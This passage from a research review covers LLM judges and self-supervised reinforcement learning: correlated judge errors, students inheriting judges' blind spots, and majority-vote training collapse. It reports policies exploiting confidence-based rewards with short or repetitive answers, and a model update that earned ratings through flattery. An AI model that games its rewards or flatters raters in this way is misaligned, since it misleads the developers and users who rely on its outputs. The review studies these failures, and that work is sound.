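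The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on recognizing them. Style accounted for part of the bias, since the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content. The score also varied with the training method, from 5.2% for a student trained through DPO on a model's preferences between two answers to 23.6% for one trained to copy the model's answers. Li and colleagues also tried to correct the bias on comparisons that people had labelled. Instructing the judge to avoid the bias did not help, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples cut their measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

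### How many judges is a panel worth?

If one judge's errors have variance v, the average error of k independent judges has variance v/k. If every pair of judges has an error correlation of φ, the variance is larger:

variance = v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges whose average would have that same variance:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

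Researchers need trusted labels to measure the correlation. They score each judge 1 on every item it gets wrong and 0 on every other item, then correlate these scores between judges. In Kohli's panel of nine judges, the mean correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. The first five judges provide about 1.96 of that. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/0.391, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

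Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, derive the same expression for pools of reward models, assuming their scores are normally distributed. If each reward model picks the better of two answers 84% of the time, nine independent ones together would be right 99.9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, nine would be right 93.0% of the time, and an unlimited number would be right 94.5% of the time.

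The table shows how Kohli's panel did on four sets of 1,000 items. In the first three sets, the judges decided how two sentences relate or which explanation fits a story, and in the last they picked the better of two chatbot answers. The prediction for independent judges uses each judge's actual error rates.

| Dataset | Effective number | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges, predicted |
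|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four, a developer who knew which judge was best would have done better using it alone than using the panel. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose mistakes closely matched those of two other judges, raised the panel's MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points.

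Better ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between the majority vote and independent voting. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of it, although the weighting used trusted labels. A third method, which also accounts for the correlations, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI. On 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, all nine judges were wrong, so no weighting of their votes could have produced the right answer. Independent judges would be expected to produce fewer than one such item.

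Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the trusted label is the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But ambiguity explains only a little, because the effective number was still 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94.

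### Twelve verdicts that removed a category

Those studies measured judges' verdicts without training on them. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models in 814 runs to test which of a judge's mistakes pass to the learner. Their students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only when the answer was more likely than not to be accepted. Each run trained the student on 750 questions and tested it on different ones.

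The graders included an answer key, five judges about the same size as the students, and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. At their ordinary settings, the small judges accepted so many wrong answers that students learned to answer nearly everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers. About 83% of Llama's answers to one set of questions were right, so any grader that strict has to reject more than half of the right answers, and the judges differ in which ones they reject.

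The small judges were especially likely to reject capitals of former states, such as Rome for the Roman Empire. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the 270 such capitals in a separate test. After training with a strict Qwen judge, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of those 187, but for only 1% of the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

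Llama correctly answered 12 of the 17 questions about former capitals in the training set, and the judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers. To test whether so few verdicts could be the cause, Yue and Vance copied another strict judge's rejections into a fixed list and changed only the verdicts on the 12 answers.

| Training answers rejected, of 12 | Former capitals Llama refused | Former capitals Qwen refused |
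|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs, and the two Llama runs with no rejections refused 9% and 54%, so the exact values are uncertain. A second test used a more lenient list, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did. In that test, Llama refused 5% of the former capitals when the list accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them. The two sets of models said "I don't know" to 8% and 6% of ordinary new questions, so the overall refusal rate did not reveal the difference.

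The same was true of the live judges. With strict judges, students refused 25.5 questions they could have answered per 100 new ones. With an answer key that rejected right answers at random, students that said "I don't know" equally often refused 26.6. The judges changed which questions the students refused but barely changed the total. Accuracy did not reveal this change either. In the lenient setting, Llama earned nearly as much true reward with two of the judges as it did at their ordinary settings, and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it had already lost about 40% of the former capitals on average, with individual runs ranging from 10% to 68%.

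The students also followed the judges' tendencies more rigidly than the judges did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones, while the student it trained refused 89% and 5%, respectively. This may be because a student can easily tell the two kinds of question apart but can't reproduce the judge's finer distinctions within each kind.

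Yue and Vance found that a jury of five judges, set to be equally strict and deciding by majority vote, did not help. The jury graded individual answers better than any of its members, but it still rejected 11 of the 12 training answers for Qwen and 10 for Llama, and its students refused 85% and 95% of the former capitals. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the three other judges that the researchers compared it with also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases.

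Llama also refused many questions that weren't about capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", it refused 83% of those it had previously been sure of and answered correctly. It refused 42% after training with equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. But an answer key can do similar damage. On one dataset, the key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because their wording didn't match. These rejections affected every kind of question, and four of the six Qwen models trained on them ended up answering "I don't know" to everything.

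### What the students did not learn

A grader's knowledge of individual answers barely helped students on new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained student with an untrained student that followed a simple rule. The untrained student sampled 32 answers to each question and said "I don't know" where they agreed least, as often as the trained student did. Students trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this rule on a 100-point scale. Those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 points higher, and those whose judge saw the reference answer scored 1.0 higher, with intervals that include zero. Overall, the graders' knowledge corrected about one answer per 100 new questions.

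When a judge accepted wrong answers in training, the effect also mostly didn't carry over to new questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points. A student can't reuse a memorised wrong answer on a different question, but it can reuse a rule about a kind of question or the form of an answer. For example, students trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

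This suggests that the number of errors a judge makes matters less than whether the errors follow a pattern the learner can recognise. Yue and Vance recommend collecting answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. This check works only if the kinds of question are narrow enough. Judges rejected 18% of the answers about capitals overall, the lowest share among the ten kinds, because most of those questions concerned familiar countries. The study covers only short factual answers, and one attempt to reproduce the effect with refusals of another sort was inconclusive because the judges' rejections did not cluster.

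### Judges from other developers, or of another design

Choosing judges from different developers should reduce preference leakage, which was much weaker between distantly related models than when one model both wrote the data and judged the student, but it does much less to reduce shared mistakes about what is correct. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven companies lowered the effective number of independent judges to 1.93. If developers could halve the correlation, nine judges would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

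Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether judges that work differently make the same mistakes. They compared three ordinary AI judges with two decision models, which return only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts, without writing out any reasoning. The judges assessed essays, dialogues and other answers that people had rated. For each decision model, the researchers took its 84 most confident errors on seven sets of ratings and checked how often the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict. The ordinary judges did so 96.0% of the time for one decision model and 86.5% for the other, compared with about 50% and 48% if the errors had been independent. More expensive judges from the same companies also repeated most of these errors.

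The human ratings may be partly responsible. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of the first model's 72 confident errors were on items that the raters disagreed about. The judges also did not have all of the raters' instructions. Even so, the overlap limits how much combining judges can help. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system in which a decision model settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an ordinary judge. With the three original judges as the second stage, this system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with the confidence threshold chosen on the test data. It often cut costs by more than half, so its main use is saving money.

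### Dropping answers on which judges disagree

Developers can also use disagreement as a warning. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and scientific questions, with judges scoring each answer against a list of criteria. Changing only the judge moved the trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, from 0.296 to 0.339.

Averaging two judges' ratings did not improve on using the better judge alone. The score was 0.296 after training with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with their average. The researchers then dropped any answer on which the two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, setting its reward to its group's average so that its advantage was zero. About 5% of answers were dropped, and the score rose to 0.347.

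The best result, 0.364, came from pairing DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, dropping some answers, and giving more weight to whichever judge was more certain of its rating. The same pair scored 0.330 with only the weighting and 0.295 with only the dropping. The second score is lower than either judge's score alone, so dropping answers doesn't help every pair by itself.

The size of the gain is uncertain. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the first pair scored 0.314 with no answers dropped, 0.273 with about 2% dropped and 0.330 with about 5% dropped. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between training runs affect the scores, and the reported HealthBench intervals account only for variation from the choice of test prompts. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the researchers trained each version five times. Their method scored 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the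 best single judge, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Dropping cases where two judges disagree also can't remove mistakes that both make. In Yue and Vance's study, most judges rejected the same former capitals, so this filter would have kept many of those verdicts. Liu and colleagues point out that the filter can also remove useful verdicts, when one judge correctly flags a danger that the other misses.

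Trusted labels allow a more precise correction because they show which sources repeat each other. Wang and colleagues show that, in their simplified model, the best weights depend on how accurate the sources are and how they are correlated. If two of three equally accurate reward models are nearly identical, those two should together count as roughly one vote. They tested weights fitted to trusted labels on questions about images and grade-school mathematics, but used them only to choose among finished answers, not to train models.

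### Evidence that the learner and its judges lack

A source whose errors have a different cause can help more than several extra similar judges. Adding a tenth similar judge to Kohli's panel raises the effective number of independent judges from 2.18 to 2.21. Adding instead a source that is as accurate as one judge but errs independently raises it to 3.18. To get that benefit, developers have to give the new source about 31% of the weight, rather than the 10% it would have in a simple vote of ten.

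A reference answer is one such source. In Yue and Vance's experiments, students lost none of the former capitals when the Qwen judge could see the reference answers and used its ordinary threshold. When the researchers forced the judge to accept only 35% of answers, its students again lost many of the capitals, though the loss beyond that caused by random rejections was smaller than with judges that saw no references. Better evidence therefore can't fully make up for a threshold that forces the judge to reject right answers.

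When nobody has a reference answer, developers can sometimes wait for the real outcome, such as whether a forecast came true, a repair held or a customer got a refund. If the outcome came after the models' training data ends, the learner and its judges can't have learned the same mistake about it from that data. They may still share a wrong expectation, but the outcome will contradict it. Outcomes are noisy, but there is no reason to expect the noise to match the models' mistakes.

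Sudjianto and Burakov's credit-card experiment, described earlier, is a small test of this, and in it outcomes were a better source of supervision than a teacher. But the experiment had tens of thousands of recorded outcomes, and many tasks produce far fewer or take months to produce them.

An outcome also has to measure the right thing. The thumbs-up ratings used in the sycophantic GPT-4o update were real outcomes, but the model could earn them through flattery. It is much harder for a model to influence whether a company pays a refund if the model only predicts the payment.

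## Can a model supply its own supervision?

When a model grades itself, the grader shares all of the learner's mistakes. But Yue and Vance showed with untrained models that agreement among a model's answers is some guide to which are right. Self-supervised methods use this agreement as a reward.

### Training on the majority answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning. It needs questions but no answers:

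1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. A program extracts the final result from each one and takes the most common result as the label.
3. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and all others get 0.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the answers, and the updated model starts again.

Test-time reinforcement learning is named for training a model on the same questions later used to test it. With this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, it fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, going from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024 and from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

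### How wrong labels can give right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the model's majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. This is because a wrong majority answer, when used as the label, still correctly gives a reward of 0 to every wrong answer that doesn't match it.

| The model's answers | Majority answer | Rewards that are right |
|---|---|---|
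| 15, 15, 12, 9, 20, 31, 8, 4 | 15 | 5 of 8 |
| 15, 15, 15, 15, 12, 9, 20, 31 | 15 | 3 of 8 |
| 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 12 | 15 | 0 of 8 |

In the first row, the two answers of 15 wrongly earn a point and the correct answer, 12, wrongly earns nothing. The other five answers are wrong and correctly earn nothing, but only because they differ from the label, 15. As more wrong answers converge on 15, more of them earn a point, and in the last row every reward is wrong. On AIME 2024, the model's answers were initially scattered, with the most common one making up only 16.6% of them.

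The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the model was wrong about 87% of the time before training, so rejecting every answer would have been about 87% accurate. GRPO also gives the most weight to rare acceptances. In the first row, each 15 gets an advantage of +1.73 and every other answer, including the right one, gets −0.58. The update therefore favours 15 even though most of the rewards are right. Only questions where the vote is right can push the model towards correct answers.

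### More votes do not fix a wrong majority

A majority vote among a model's answers can be wrong because of an unlucky sample or because the model favours a wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes for questions with two possible answers. If the model answers correctly 60% of the time, a vote of five is right 68% of the time and a vote of 65 is right 95% of the time. If it answers correctly only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 5%. The votes are equally lopsided in both cases, so it is impossible to tell the cases apart from the votes alone. The paper's proposed method makes more cautious updates when the vote is split, which addresses only unlucky samples.

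Training then makes the favoured answer more common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that each round of training, if it ran to its optimum, would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Training with a perfect checker would do the same for right answers. With β = 1, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because each round measures it from the previous round's model. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but as long as the majority answer stays the same, the model keeps moving towards giving it every time, which He, Zuo and colleagues call sharpening.

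### Small sets and large ones

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the majority vote among its own answers as the reward. Its accuracy at first matched that of a model trained on true labels, then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

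Tuning delayed the collapse, but nearly every setting eventually led to it, and the most stable combination that He and colleagues found lasted about 1,000 steps. Sampling more answers per question made the collapse come sooner. With 32 answers it came within 180 steps, while with eight or fewer the model stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A larger sample gives a steadier vote, which probably reinforces the same answer more consistently, whether or not it is right.

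In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those trained on 512 or more learned to exploit the reward. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. Consistent with this, the model trained on 512 problems drifted about twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. Test sets such as AIME are small enough to fall within the stable range.

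Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training also tended to gain more from training on true labels. A short training run without labels could therefore help developers choose a base model.

### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

Training can also reward a model for confidence in its output, which doesn't require comparing final answers. He et al. tested four such rewards.

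| Reward | What it measures | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all the answer's tokens | Answers became too short |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Answers became repetitive |
| Token-level entropy | How concentrated the model's probabilities are at each token | Answers became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | How far those probabilities are from uniform | Accuracy declined gradually |

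The first failure occurs because an answer's score is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes this penalty for length, but the model can then raise its average by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

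A developer could freeze the model that measures confidence, so that the policy can't change its own grader. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the policy exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, but didn't exploit a scorer that changed with the policy during the 150 steps tested. In other studies that ran self-certainty for longer, it collapsed.

### Problems lost behind a stable average

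Majority-vote training can make a model worse on some problems without lowering its average score. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems from MATH-500 and AIME 2025 while training three models. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems. They learned to solve another 0.7%, but their accuracy fell on 21.6%.

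The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, lost accuracy on 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems and learned 0.2% of them, yet its reported average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If its accuracy on all of the degraded problems had fallen to zero, the average could not have exceeded 46.2%, so the model must still have solved many of them some of the time, unless the reported score comes from an earlier point in training.

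On the problems that this model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues found that the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer has changed since the previous step, can serve as a warning sign without labels. It rose early, then dropped before accuracy visibly fell. But a falling flip rate shows only that the model has settled on its answers, which may be right.

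Lin and colleagues' method uses the flip rate to weaken or skip risky updates and give a small reward to common minority answers. For Llama, it cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% and raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods without an outside signal can delay collapse but can't correct a consistently wrong majority.

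### Does the model learn anything new?

If training only sharpens a model's existing preferences, the model can at best learn to give its initial majority answer every time, so its accuracy can't exceed that of its initial majority vote. Results from He and colleagues mostly fit this view. They trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time, to be confident in its answers. The training changed whether the model's most likely answer was right for only three of the problems.

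But models trained on whole test sets have passed that limit. Before training, the most common of 1,024 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 50.8% of problems. After majority-vote training, the model's individual answers were right 68.1% of the time. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3% and 48.9%. According to He and colleagues, the benchmark was AIME 2024, but the scores after training match those that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition. The sharpening theorem treats each problem separately and assumes that its majority answer never changes. In practice, training on one problem affects the answers to others, so a wrong majority answer can become right.

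Passing the limit still doesn't require new mathematical ability. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of those of medium difficulty, so something other than difficulty was lowering its scores. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, out of a maximum of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were right. Learning to finish an answer and stop probably accounts for much of the gain in accuracy.

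Scores can also rise when the labels carry almost no information. He et al. trained a model on its own majority answers to 32 problems, chosen because those answers were wrong. After 100 steps every label was still wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had improved. Random rewards have also raised some Qwen models' scores, and memorised test problems may again be part of the reason. Majority-vote training can therefore make a model more accurate than its initial majority votes, but there is little evidence that it teaches a model much it couldn't already do.

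### How much outside checking is enough?

On some tasks, a model can check answers much more easily than it can find them. In a study by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers to reach a target and then judged their own solutions. The judgments became less accurate around step 200, as the policy shifted toward exploiting them, but then recovered, and the true reward kept rising. A model already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to over 80%, but the base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

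For harder tasks, an outside check on the majority answer may be enough. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems and used a Lean-based system to try to prove the majority answer to each. If the proof succeeded, answers that matched the majority earned the reward. If it failed, the majority answer got a small penalty, and the reward for each remaining answer depended on how common it was among them. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks.

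| Model | Majority vote | Majority vote with proof check | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

The check matched true labels even though 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong, mainly because of mistakes in translating problems into Lean.

Another comparison suggests caution about these small differences. One variant rewarded the majority answer even when the proof failed. As described, this is the same reward as plain voting, yet the variant scored 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2, as much as seven points lower. Unless the two set-ups differed in some other way, chance differences between runs can be larger than the one to three points gained from the proof check.

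Developers can also buy true labels for a few problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first confirmed that wrong votes were the main cause of collapse, since training stayed stable when they left out the problems with wrong votes. Labelling a random 20% of problems didn't prevent the collapse, presumably because most of the wrong votes remained. They therefore looked for the labels that would change the update most:

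gap = √(sum over answers of (advantage with the true label − advantage with the vote)²)

For the first row of the earlier table, the gap is 4.4. If the model had written another wrong number instead of 12, the true label would have given every answer an advantage of zero, and the gap would be 2.8. For the last row, which has one 12 and seven 15s, the gap is 5.7. True labels are therefore most valuable for problems where the model's majority vote is wrong but it still sometimes finds the right answer. On those problems, a true label stops training from reinforcing the wrong answer and makes it reinforce the right one.

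Calculating the gap requires the true label, so a small classifier predicts the gap from the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and the spread of its votes. The method trains on the votes that look reliable, gets true labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, and drops the rest. With labels for 20% of problems, it consistently beat plain majority voting and came much closer to the results of training with every label.

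Even an inaccurate checker can help if it only adjusts how much each answer's vote counts. The method in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives extra weight to answers that pass a check by an outside tool. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were right, yet training on the weighted vote produced better models than training on the plain vote in all 15 comparisons. If only 10% of a model's answers to a hard problem are right, an answer that passes and has a 30% chance of being right is three times as likely to be right as a typical one. Discarding every answer that failed the check made the results worse, perhaps because it left too few votes.
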